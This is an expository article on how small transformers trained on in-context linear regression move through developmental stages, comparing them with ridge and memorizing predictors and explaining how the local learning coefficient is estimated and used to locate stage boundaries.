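# Developmental stages of transformers trained on in-context linear regression

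## The regression task and its two best predictors

In-context linear regression is a small artificial prediction problem that researchers use to study learning in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each input is a list of examples, each of which pairs a vector $x$ with a number $y$. One hidden linear rule generates all the pairs in a list. The list ends with a vector whose number is missing, and the network has to output that number. Each list follows a different rule, so the network can do well only by using the examples in that list.

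Most of the evidence on how this ability develops during training comes from two papers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on a new rule for every list. They divided its training into five stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the error. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a family of transformers that differed in how many rules their data contained. At intermediate numbers of rules, a network first came close to a general regression method and later moved towards one that fits only the rules in its training data. Both papers compare the networks with predictors that have exact formulas.

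A transformer is a stack of layers that takes in a sequence of vectors and returns a sequence of the same length. In each layer, several attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. According to *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), the main limits on what such a network can compute are the number of layers, the number of heads and the length of the internal vectors (the width).

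Training starts from random values of the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. At each step, an optimizer computes the error on a batch of sequences and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can later measure how the network behaved at each saved moment. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. Researchers can compare runs that differ only in their seed to see how much a result depends on chance.

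In-context learning is the use of examples in the input to predict better, without changing the weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a language model that receives a few French words with their English translations, then another French word, and outputs its translation. Training produces this ability by changing the weights, so the ability can appear, improve or decay from one checkpoint to the next.

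### How the data are generated

The hidden rule behind a sequence is a vector $t$ of $D$ regression coefficients, which the literature calls a task. In the basic version of the problem, the experimenter draws a new task for every sequence from the standard Gaussian distribution $N(0, I)$, so that each coefficient is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The experimenter then draws $K$ input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_K$, also from $N(0, I)$, and computes a label for each:

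$$y_k = t^\top x_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The term $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. This variance is the lowest expected squared error any predictor can achieve, even one given the true task.

Both groups encode every $x_k$ and every $y_k$ as a vector of length $D+1$ before feeding the sequence to the transformer. The vector for $x_k$ is a zero followed by $x_k$, and the vector for $y_k$ is $y_k$ followed by $D$ zeros. The two kinds alternate, so the sequence has $2K$ positions. The first component of the network's output at the position of $x_k$ is its prediction $\hat y_k$. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so this prediction can depend on $x_k$ and the $k-1$ earlier pairs, but not on $y_k$. One pass through the network yields $K$ predictions for the same task, the first made with no examples and the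 last with $K-1$.

The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is the squared error averaged over all these context lengths:

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat y_k - y_k)^2\right].$$

Averaging over every position, rather than scoring only the last, helps the experiments distinguish between regression methods. As Carroll and colleagues point out, many methods give nearly the same answer when they have enough examples, so the differences show up mainly in the early predictions.

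The early positions also account for most of the loss. A network that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of $D + \sigma^2$, because $t^\top x$ has variance $D$. This error is 4.125 when $D = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. If every sequence has a new task, no network can do better on the first prediction, and with $K = 8$ the first position alone adds about 0.52 to the average loss. A list with fewer than $D$ examples also leaves some directions of $t$ unobserved.

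Garg and colleagues introduced the linear version of this problem to study whether a model has learned to learn from examples or is only looking up a task from its training data. When a language model translates a word after a few examples, researchers cannot easily tell which it is doing, because they can neither list the tasks in the training data nor write down the best possible answer. With linear regression, they can do both. The main experiments of Garg and colleagues used 20 dimensions and no noise. Ordinary least squares is optimal in this setting and becomes exact once the list holds 20 examples. Their trained transformer had an error, divided by the dimension, of 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. The later work adds noise to the labels, which makes ridge regression the optimal method instead of least squares.

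### Task diversity

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made the other change to the problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Real training data cover only a limited sample of the tasks one might want a model to perform. To imitate this, they drew a finite set of $M$ tasks from $N(0, I)$ before training and picked the task for each training sequence at random from that set. The inputs and noise were new for every sequence, so only the tasks recurred.

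The task diversity $M$ is the number of distinct tasks in the training data, with $M = \infty$ meaning that every sequence has a fresh task. At a fixed number of training sequences, raising $M$ adds tasks without adding data, so there are fewer sequences for each task. For finite $M$, there are two losses to measure. The in-distribution loss uses new sequences built from the $M$ training tasks. The out-of-distribution (OOD) loss uses sequences whose tasks are freshly drawn from the Gaussian, and it shows whether a network can handle tasks that were absent from its training.

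### Three reference predictors

Each of the three predictors below estimates the task as $\hat t$ and outputs $\hat t^\top x_k$. They differ in how they use the context and what they assume about the tasks.

The simplest ignores the examples. It uses the mean $\bar t$ of the task distribution:

$$\hat y_k = \bar t^{\,\top} x_k.$$

For fresh Gaussian tasks the mean is zero, so this predictor outputs zero for every input. For a finite set of $M$ training tasks, it uses their average, which is close to zero when $M$ is large but can be far from zero when $M$ is small. At $M = 1$ the average is the task itself, so a network needs no examples. This predictor has the lowest loss of any that ignores the context.

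The best use of the context follows from a short derivation that Raventós and colleagues give in their appendix. Squared error is smallest, on average, when the prediction equals the mean of $y_k$ given everything in the context. The noise averages to zero, so this mean is $\hat t_k^{\,\top} x_k$, where $\hat t_k$ is the mean of the task given the examples seen so far. Bayes' rule supplies that mean. Every candidate task receives a weight, which is its prior probability $p(t)$ multiplied by a likelihood that falls as the task fits the examples less well:

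$$\hat t_k = \frac{\int t\, p(t)\, L_k(t)\, dt}{\int p(t)\, L_k(t)\, dt}, \qquad L_k(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(y_j - t^\top x_j\right)^2\right).$$

Both of the optimal predictors come out of this one formula. Only the prior differs.

If the prior is the Gaussian $N(0, I)$, the product of prior and likelihood is again a Gaussian in $t$, and its mean is

$$\hat t_k^{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

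where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs $x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}$ and $Y$ lists their labels. This is the ridge predictor, that is, least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Without the term $\sigma^2 I$ the formula would be ordinary least squares, which fits noise eagerly when examples are few. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, strongly in directions that the inputs have barely explored and weakly in directions where there is plenty of evidence. With no examples the estimate is zero. The penalty is exactly $\sigma^2$ because the noise has that variance and the coefficients have variance 1.

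Suppose instead that the prior gives equal probability to the $M$ training tasks $t_1, \dots, t_M$ and none to anything else. The integrals become sums:

$$\hat t_k^{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_k(t_m)\, t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_k(t_m)}.$$

dMMSE stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. It can also be called the memorizing predictor, because a network could compute it only if its weights stored the training tasks in some form. Its estimate is an average of those tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the context. With no examples in the context, every task counts equally, so the predictor gives the same prediction as the mean task.

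Ridge has the lowest possible expected loss when every sequence has a fresh Gaussian task, and the memorizing predictor does when the tasks come from the finite set. A network that reached the lowest possible expected training loss at finite $M$ would therefore match the memorizing predictor and have a higher OOD loss than ridge. But Raventós and colleagues found that above a certain value of $M$, the task diversity threshold, their networks ended near ridge instead.

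Neither formula describes what a transformer does internally. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can compute ridge regression in principle, but their construction uses a fixed number of layers to add each example to the solution, so more examples require proportionally more layers. Networks with two layers and up to 15 examples cannot use this construction, so if their outputs match ridge, they presumably compute them another way. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether their transformers can reproduce either formula on every possible input. When researchers report that a network is close to ridge, they mean that the average squared difference between its predictions and those of ridge is small on a set of test sequences.

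### A worked example

The difference is easiest to see in one dimension, where a task is a single slope. Let the training set contain two tasks, $t = 1$ and $t = -0.5$, and let $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. The context holds one pair, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.4$.

Ridge divides $xy$ by $x^2 + \sigma^2$, which gives $0.4 / 1.125 \approx 0.36$. This is the observed slope, pulled slightly towards zero.

The memorizing predictor weights the two stored slopes by how well each fits the label. Slope 1 misses the label by 0.6 and gets the weight $\exp(-0.36/0.25) \approx 0.237$. Slope $-0.5$ misses by 0.9 and gets $\exp(-0.81/0.25) \approx 0.039$. After normalization the weights are about 0.86 and 0.14, and the estimate is $0.86 \times 1 + 0.14 \times (-0.5) \approx 0.79$. If the data come from one of the two training tasks, 0.79 is the better estimate, because neither task has a slope near 0.36 and the evidence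 favours slope 1.

Now let the examples come from a new task, $t = 0.4$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the noise happens to be zero and every example is the pair $x = 1$, $y = 0.4$.

| Pairs in the context | Ridge estimate | Memorizing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.388 | 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.397 | 1.000 |

As examples accumulate, the ridge estimate approaches the true slope, while the memorizing estimate approaches 1, the stored slope nearest to the truth. Random inputs and noise would make both paths more jagged without changing their limits. In the long run, ridge has an expected squared error of 0.125 on this new task, which is the noise floor. The memorizing predictor has an error of $0.6^2 + 0.125 = 0.485$, which is worse than the 0.285 from always predicting zero.

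On a training task, the memorizing predictor has the advantage. After a single pair $x = 1$, $y = 1$, ridge estimates a slope of 0.89, while the memorizing predictor is within 0.001 of the true slope. The advantage shrinks with more examples, since both estimates converge to the true task when it is in the training set. Carroll and colleagues note that the two predictors differ most on early predictions, especially when there are too few examples to determine all $D$ coefficients.

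### Why the two predictors converge as tasks are added

A third training task with slope 0.3 would fit the pair $x = 1$, $y = 0.4$ much better than the other two. Adding it to the example lowers the memorizing estimate from 0.79 to 0.41, not far from ridge. With many examples from the unseen task $t = 0.4$, the estimate now settles at 0.3 instead of 1, because each additional training task fills in some of the space between the old ones.

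The general argument uses the law of large numbers. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the memorizing formula by $M$ makes each an average over $M$ independent draws from the Gaussian. As $M$ grows, these averages converge to the two integrals whose ratio is the ridge estimate, so for any fixed context the memorizing predictor converges to ridge with probability 1. At large $M$, ridge is nearly optimal even for the finite training set, but for every finite $M$ a network could still lower its training loss slightly by specializing in the tasks in that set.

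How large $M$ must be depends heavily on the dimension. When the context is long, the memorizing predictor in effect picks the training task nearest to the true one, and in many dimensions even the nearest of a great many random vectors is still far away. Garg and colleagues calculated that in their 20-dimensional problem, using the best of 10,000 stored vectors would leave an error of around 0.5, and the best of 32 million around 0.2. Their transformer had an error below 0.001 with 40 examples, which rules out a simple lookup of stored vectors. The gap is smaller in 8 dimensions, but Raventós and colleagues report that the memorizing predictor still does significantly worse than ridge on new tasks when $M$ is in the tens of thousands. A network trained on that many tasks can therefore be recognizably close to one predictor and not the other.

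### The two main experimental set-ups

In their main regression experiments, Hoogland and colleagues set $M = \infty$, where ridge is the only optimum and a model cannot specialize in a finite set of tasks. Carroll and colleagues varied $M$ and held almost everything else fixed.

| | Hoogland and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 51,717 | 2.65 million |
| Layers | 2 | 2 |
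| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 4 |
| Width | 64 | 512 |
| Task dimension $D$ | 4 | 8 |
| Pairs per sequence $K$ | 8 | 16 |
| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Task diversity $M$ | ∞ | 23 values from 1 to 32,768, and ∞ |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Sequences per batch | 256 | 1,024 |
| Sequences in total | 128 million | 153.6 million |
| Learning rate | rises to 0.003 over the first half of training, then falls | rises to 0.003 over 50,000 steps, then stays constant |
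| Seeds | 5 | 1 |
| Checkpoints | 190 | 2,203 |

Both groups used the Adam optimizer, a standard variant of gradient descent, and neither added weight decay, the usual penalty that pushes weights towards zero. If weights shrink in these runs, no explicit term in the loss is causing it.

The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, follows a different schedule in the two experiments. In the runs of Hoogland and colleagues, it falls throughout the second half of training. This by itself slows any further change in the network, so the schedule may partly explain a late period with little change in those runs. Carroll and colleagues hold the rate constant after step 50,000, so the schedule cannot cause a change of direction after that step.

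Carroll and colleagues also nested their task sets by drawing one long sequence of tasks and using the first $M$ for each value of $M$. Every smaller set is therefore contained in every larger one, and the first task is in all of them. All their networks started from the same initial weights. These choices make networks trained with different $M$ easier to compare, but the main experiment used only one seed, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary with different initial weights.

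Their numbers are also not directly comparable to those of Raventós and colleagues, who worked in 8 dimensions too but with twice the noise variance. The standard network in that earlier study was deeper and narrower, with 8 layers, 2 heads per layer and a width of 128.

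## How stages are found with the local learning coefficient

The loss alone gives little information about most of a training run. In Hoogland and colleagues' main run, 94% of the total fall in loss comes within the first 40,000 of 500,000 steps. The curve is nearly flat after that, although the weights keep changing. To divide the whole run into stages, the group needed a second quantity that they could measure at any checkpoint without deciding in advance what the network should learn.

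The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights give the same outputs. It measures degeneracy, which is the presence of directions in weight space along which the loss changes little or not at all. A lower LLC means more degeneracy.

### Volume scaling

Suppose that the loss $\ell$ has a local minimum at the weights $w^*$. Draw a small ball around $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. A stricter tolerance $\varepsilon$ leaves a smaller volume. For small $\varepsilon$, the volume follows the law

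$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. Watanabe discovered the law for the weight space as a whole. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single point.

If $m = 1$, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. The LLC is therefore also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

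An example with a single weight shows how exponents differ. If $\ell = w^2$, the loss stays within $\varepsilon$ when $|w| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This interval has width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If $\ell = w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ falls 10,000-fold, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, the interval for $w^2$ shrinks 100-fold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, while the interval for $w^4$ shrinks only 10-fold, from 0.2 to 0.02.

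When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions to the LLC add up. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic direction 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC is 3/2 for $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$ and 1 for $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$. It is also 1 for $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ with an unused third weight, so losses with quite different shapes can have the same LLC. The logarithm matters when low-loss regions cross. For $\ell = w_1^2 w_2^2$, the loss is zero along both axes, and within the square from $-1$ to $1$ the low-loss area is $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$, which gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

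Researchers more often describe the flatness of a minimum by its curvature, which is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. But the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is 0, as it is for a weight with no effect, so curvature at the minimum cannot distinguish the two cases. In two dimensions, $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$ both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, while their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Curvature can also differ when the LLC is the same. The function $100w^2$ has 100 times the curvature of $w^2$ and a narrower low-loss interval, but a 10,000-fold cut in tolerance still shrinks that interval 100-fold, just as it does for $w^2$. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing the LLC as the broadness of a basin.

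The LLC is at most half the number of weights, a value it reaches at a minimum where the loss is quadratic in every direction. The regression transformer has 51,717 weights, so its upper limit is about 25,859. During training, the estimated LLC rises by only about 170, under 1% of that limit, before it starts to fall.

A falling LLC during training means that the network needs less precise weights. Many papers treat a lower LLC as a sign of a simpler network, but such a network does not necessarily compute a simpler function. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-weight model that outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at the weight that produces the identity and 1/16 at the weight that produces the table. The table has the lower LLC only because this model can produce it with little precision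 in $w$.

### The estimator

Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a space of so many dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. They start from a checkpoint $w^*$ and consider random weights near it, with probability density

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on a dataset of $n$ sequences. The factor $n\beta$ sets how strongly the density favours low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours weights close to the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss over this density, multiplied by $n\beta$:

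$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

The one-weight examples show why this recovers the exponent. Without the $\gamma$ term, if the loss is $a w^k$ with $k$ even, a change of variables shows that the average of $n\beta\,a w^k$ is exactly $1/k$ for any $a > 0$. This gives 1/2 for a quadratic and 1/4 for a quartic. In a degenerate direction, the samples can move a long way before the loss rises much, so the average rise is small.

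To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with random noise added. From the current weights, each step moves by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla \ell_m(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big) + \text{noise},$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on a small batch of $m$ sequences, $\eta$ is the step size, and the noise on each weight has variance $\eta$. The gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. A run of such steps is a chain. The early part of a chain, the burn-in, still depends on the starting point, so researchers discard it. They average the batch losses over the remaining steps and over several independent chains, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by $n\beta$.

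For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps from each checkpoint and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each chain. They set $n\beta = 66.7$, $\gamma = 13.3$ and $\eta = 0.0003$, with batches of 1,024 sequences from a fixed dataset of about a million. They measured 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced evenly over the run and 90 spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts many checkpoints early in training. The sampling took 9.5 million steps in total, 19 times as many as the training run. They also reset the random seed before each checkpoint so that every checkpoint received the same noise and batches. In their comparison, this made the LLC curve smoother without changing its shape.

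### How the sampling fails

The estimator returns a number even when the sampling has gone wrong. If the gradient term is too large for the step size, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate becomes far too large. If the steps are too small, the chain ends before it has fully spread out, and the estimate is too low. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the chain can move to weights with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues add that a pull that is too strong overwhelms the gradient, so the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss.

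Many of these failures show up in plots of the running estimate against the number of sampling steps. In a healthy chain the estimate levels off, while a slow upward drift can mean that it is much too low. Settings that work at the end of training can diverge at earlier checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues therefore swept over a grid of step sizes, temperatures and pull strengths, and checked their choice on a subset of earlier checkpoints.

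### From an LLC curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues place a boundary wherever the LLC curve has a plateau. They base this on Bayesian learning, where the most probable weights can jump from one region to another as data accumulate (the section on the trade-off between loss and complexity gives the formula). By analogy, they expect the LLC in ordinary training to level off while the network stays near one kind of solution and change while it moves to another. They do not claim to have proved that the analogy holds.

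The raw LLC estimates are noisy, so the group fits a smooth curve to them with a Gaussian process. They then compute the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a stage boundary at each maximum or minimum of the curve, where the slope passes through zero. The curve can also flatten and then continue in the same direction without its slope reaching zero. In that case, they count a checkpoint as a boundary if the size of the slope has a local minimum there and is below a set tolerance.

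The result depends on four choices:

- the spacing of the checkpoints
- the amount of smoothing
- the use of time or its logarithm
- the tolerance

Once these choices are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgment. For a given smooth curve, turning points don't depend on the tolerance or on whether the slope is taken against time or log time, because a slope of exactly zero is zero on both scales and passes any tolerance. Boundaries at pauses within a rise or a fall depend on both choices.

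| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | LLC curve at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | pause in a rise |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | maximum |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | pause in a fall |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | minimum |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | end of training |

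In LR1 the network learns to predict without using the context, and in LR2 it learns to use the context. During LR3 and LR4 the loss barely changes, but the LLC falls by about a third of its earlier increase, while many weights shrink towards zero.

LR5 is the least well supported of the five stages. The estimated local learning coefficient rises by 3.56 during LR5, which is less than the standard deviation of 4.2 (averaged over training) that Hoogland and colleagues report from repeating the estimation with different sampling seeds. Differences between checkpoints on the same curve should be more precise than that figure suggests, because the estimates use the same noise at every checkpoint. They also found the same five stages in all five training seeds, but reported no significant change in behaviour or structure during LR5.

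### Comparison with the loss and the Hessian

The boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are also clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC mainly confirms them. It is more useful for finding the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000 steps.

To test whether ordinary curvature would work as well as the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the Hessian's trace (the total curvature) and its largest eigenvalues (the curvature in the steepest directions) over the same run. These measures rise with the LLC early in LR2, but start to fall at around 20,000 steps, while the LLC is still rising. The curvature measures and the LLC all fall at the start of LR3, but at around 120,000 steps the curvature starts to rise again while the LLC keeps falling.

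The group concludes that the Hessian statistics show only one of the four boundaries. Judging by the timing, this is presumably the one between LR3 and LR4, at 126,000 steps. That boundary is only a pause in the LLC curve and is not clearly visible in the loss, so a turn in the Hessian statistics, which are computed independently, is useful support for it. The count favors the LLC, though, because it takes the LLC boundaries as the ones to be found. A rule based on the Hessian would also place a boundary at 20,000 steps, where the curvature turns, but the LLC rule places none there. Only other evidence about what the network does can show which division of the run is more informative.

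### Tests against known values

Exact LLCs are known for very few models. The main one is the deep linear network, a stack of matrices with no nonlinear operations between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different stacks have the same product, so its minima are highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, both at minima they had constructed and at weights they had found by training.

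Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) ran a stricter version of this test in *From Global to Local*. The earlier study had compared its estimates with the lowest LLC among all the global minima, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the point measured. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated points whose LLC they could compute exactly, both typical minima and the most degenerate ones in the network. They then compared five sampling methods over a range of step sizes.

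Plain SGLD, the sampler used in both of the main regression studies, did worse than variants that adapt the step size to each weight. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Its estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. If the same bias holds in transformers, it would exaggerate real increases in degeneracy, and the falls of 12.3 and 44.1 in the estimated learning coefficient would be too large. The direction of these changes would be more reliable, since this bias exaggerates a fall without creating one.

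For finding stages, the order of the estimates matters more than their absolute size, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often two estimates had the same order as the true values. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. In a small language model, where the true values are unknown, one of these samplers gave consistent LLC curves for individual attention heads, but plain SGLD did not. With a badly chosen step size, plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong numbers without any obvious warning. The stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found therefore depend on their careful tuning. Repeating the regression measurements with an adaptive sampler would check those boundaries directly.

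The usual proofs that SGLD draws correct samples assume that the gradient does not grow too fast as the weights move away from a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with more than one layer, and they argue that it is unlikely to hold for degenerate models in general. It is still not known why the method works as well as it does. They also note that deep linear networks do not contain every kind of degeneracy, so the method may work on these networks and still fail on a transformer.

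### Measuring away from a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that estimates are stable throughout training if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough. They cite earlier work on small autoencoders with similar results. They offer no theory to explain this, but suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some function other than the loss, one that has a critical point at the checkpoint.

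If the loss near a checkpoint still has a slope $g$ in some direction and is otherwise flat, the sampled weights drift downhill, which lowers the LLC estimate by $(n\beta)^2 g^2/\gamma$. With the settings above, a slope of 0.1 lowers it by about 3.3. Some curvature would shrink this effect but not reverse its sign. Part of the rise in the LLC early in training could therefore come from the slope flattening out. The falls in LR3 and LR4 are harder to explain this way, because the slope would have to grow while the loss levels off.

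Stabilizing the estimates also makes them less local. Lau and colleagues recommend $\beta = 1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 75,600 for a dataset of a million sequences. Hoogland and colleagues found that such a large value requires very small steps, larger batches and longer chains. They describe replacing it with $m/\log m$, where $m$ is the batch size. This would be about 148 for the regression model, although the value they list is 66.7. By the estimator's formula, an LLC estimate of 150 at $n\beta = 66.7$ means that the sampled weights have an average loss 2.25 above that of the checkpoint, which is as much as the network's loss falls during the whole of LR2. The samples therefore come from networks that have lost most of their ability to do the task, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerance for added loss goes to zero.

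At this distance the estimate also depends on curvature, which the true LLC does not. For a direction with loss $a w^2$, the density with the $\gamma$ term included is still Gaussian, and the contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \gamma/(2n\beta a)}.$$

With $\gamma = 13.3$ and $n\beta = 66.7$, the estimate is 0.45 for $a = 1$, 0.25 for $a = 0.1$ and 0.05 for $a = 0.01$, while the exact value is 1/2 in all three cases. So a shallow quadratic direction can look like a quartic one, and an even shallower one can look like an unused weight. The estimate is better understood as a measure of how much the loss rises under perturbations of a certain size than as the exact exponent. A plateau or turn in the estimate can still mark a real change in the network, but there is weaker support for the claim that the change is in degeneracy rather than curvature.

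*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't require the checkpoint to be a minimum of the loss. It measures the volume of weights that leave the network's outputs nearly unchanged, instead of the volume with nearly the same loss. Every checkpoint is a minimum of this change in outputs, because the change is zero there. The method therefore doesn't need a pull toward the checkpoint, which the paper calls "ad-hoc". It also needs only a small number of samples. However, its volumes measure something slightly different, because they don't depend on whether a change in the outputs makes the predictions better or worse.

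A smaller departure from the theory is that the training loss averages over eight predictions from the same sequence, while the definition assumes independent observations. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimates at eight checkpoints with sequences of varying length, which satisfies the assumption. The checkpoints ranked in the same order, and the values were nearly identical except at the last checkpoint, where the standard estimate was higher.

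### The learning rate as a possible cause

The learning rate may itself influence the LLC. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates led to lower LLC estimates. In the regression runs of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC falls from step 40,000 to step 320,000, mostly before the learning rate peaks at step 250,000, then rises slightly near the end as the rate approaches zero.

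The late stages could partly reflect the learning rate schedule, but the match does not show that the schedule causes the decline, because it is loose and the classifier used a different optimizer. Repeating the runs with other seeds cannot resolve this if every run follows the same schedule. A run at a constant learning rate would be more informative.

### Comparing values between studies

An LLC estimate has little meaning without the settings used to produce it. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that even in theory, a local measurement requires choosing how large a neighbourhood to consider. In practice, the neighbourhood depends on $n\beta$, $\gamma$, the step size and the chain length. Lau and colleagues therefore advise comparing values between models that share a context, such as models that differ in only one training setting.

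Carroll and colleagues ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps on their regression transformers and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. They set $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and the step size to 0.00005. With these values, the pull towards the checkpoint removes only about 0.1% of a displacement over an entire chain, so in a flat direction the limited number of steps keeps the samples local. With the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, the pull removes about 0.2% of a displacement at each step, and a weight with no effect on the loss settles into a spread of about 0.27 around its starting value.

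An LLC of 100 would therefore mean different things in the two studies, even if one network didn't have about 50 times as many weights as the other. Researchers can instead compare the shapes of the curves, such as whether the LLC rises or falls as a network moves from one kind of prediction to another.

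## The first two stages: predicting without context, then from context

In its first 1,000 training steps, the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues learns to output a number close to zero for every input. Over the next 39,000 steps, it learns to estimate the task from the examples. These two stages are the easiest to explain because several groups have solved the training of simplified attention models exactly. Those models go through a similar plateau where they predict zero.

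### LR1: predictions shrink towards zero

An untrained transformer's outputs are unrelated to the labels, so their mean square adds directly to the expected loss. The network can therefore lower its loss by shrinking its outputs before it has learned anything about regression. Hoogland and colleagues found that the mean squared prediction falls during LR1 and reaches a minimum of about 0.1 slightly after the stage ends.

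Between LR1 and LR2, the loss should therefore level off near $D + \sigma^2 = 4.125$, the error of always predicting zero. Outputs with a mean square of 0.1 raise the loss to about 4.23 if they are unrelated to the labels, and lower it to about 4.03 if they are a weak but correctly scaled guess.

Early in training, networks trained on a finite set of tasks approach the mean task's prediction rather than a prediction of zero. Hoogland and colleagues found a parallel in a small language model. By about step 900, it had learned to predict the next token from the current token alone, before it made much use of earlier text.

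### LR2: the in-context learning score

No predictor can have a loss below 1.375, because the first four positions have too few examples to determine the task. With 0, 1, 2 and 3 examples, 4, 3, 2 and 1 directions of the task are unobserved, and each adds 1 to the expected squared error. This averages 1.25 over the eight positions, and the noise adds 0.125. Using the context can therefore lower the loss from 4.125 by at most 2.75. In LR2 the loss falls by 2.21, about four fifths of that maximum.

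To see which positions improve, Hoogland and colleagues use the in-context learning score, which is the loss at a later position minus the loss at an earlier one:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{k_1:k_2} = \ell_{k_2} - \ell_{k_1}, \qquad k_1 < k_2.$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the expected squared error of the prediction for $y_k$. A predictor that ignores the context scores zero, and a more negative score means the extra examples help more. The score does not measure the overall level of the loss.

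Hoogland and colleagues computed the score from position 1 to position 4, and from position 4 to position 8. At position 4 the network has seen three examples, nearly enough to determine four coefficients, so the first score measures how well it locates the task. The second measures how much it gains from four more examples, which mainly reduce the remaining error. The researchers do not assume that the network separates these two steps, and ridge regression does not separate them.

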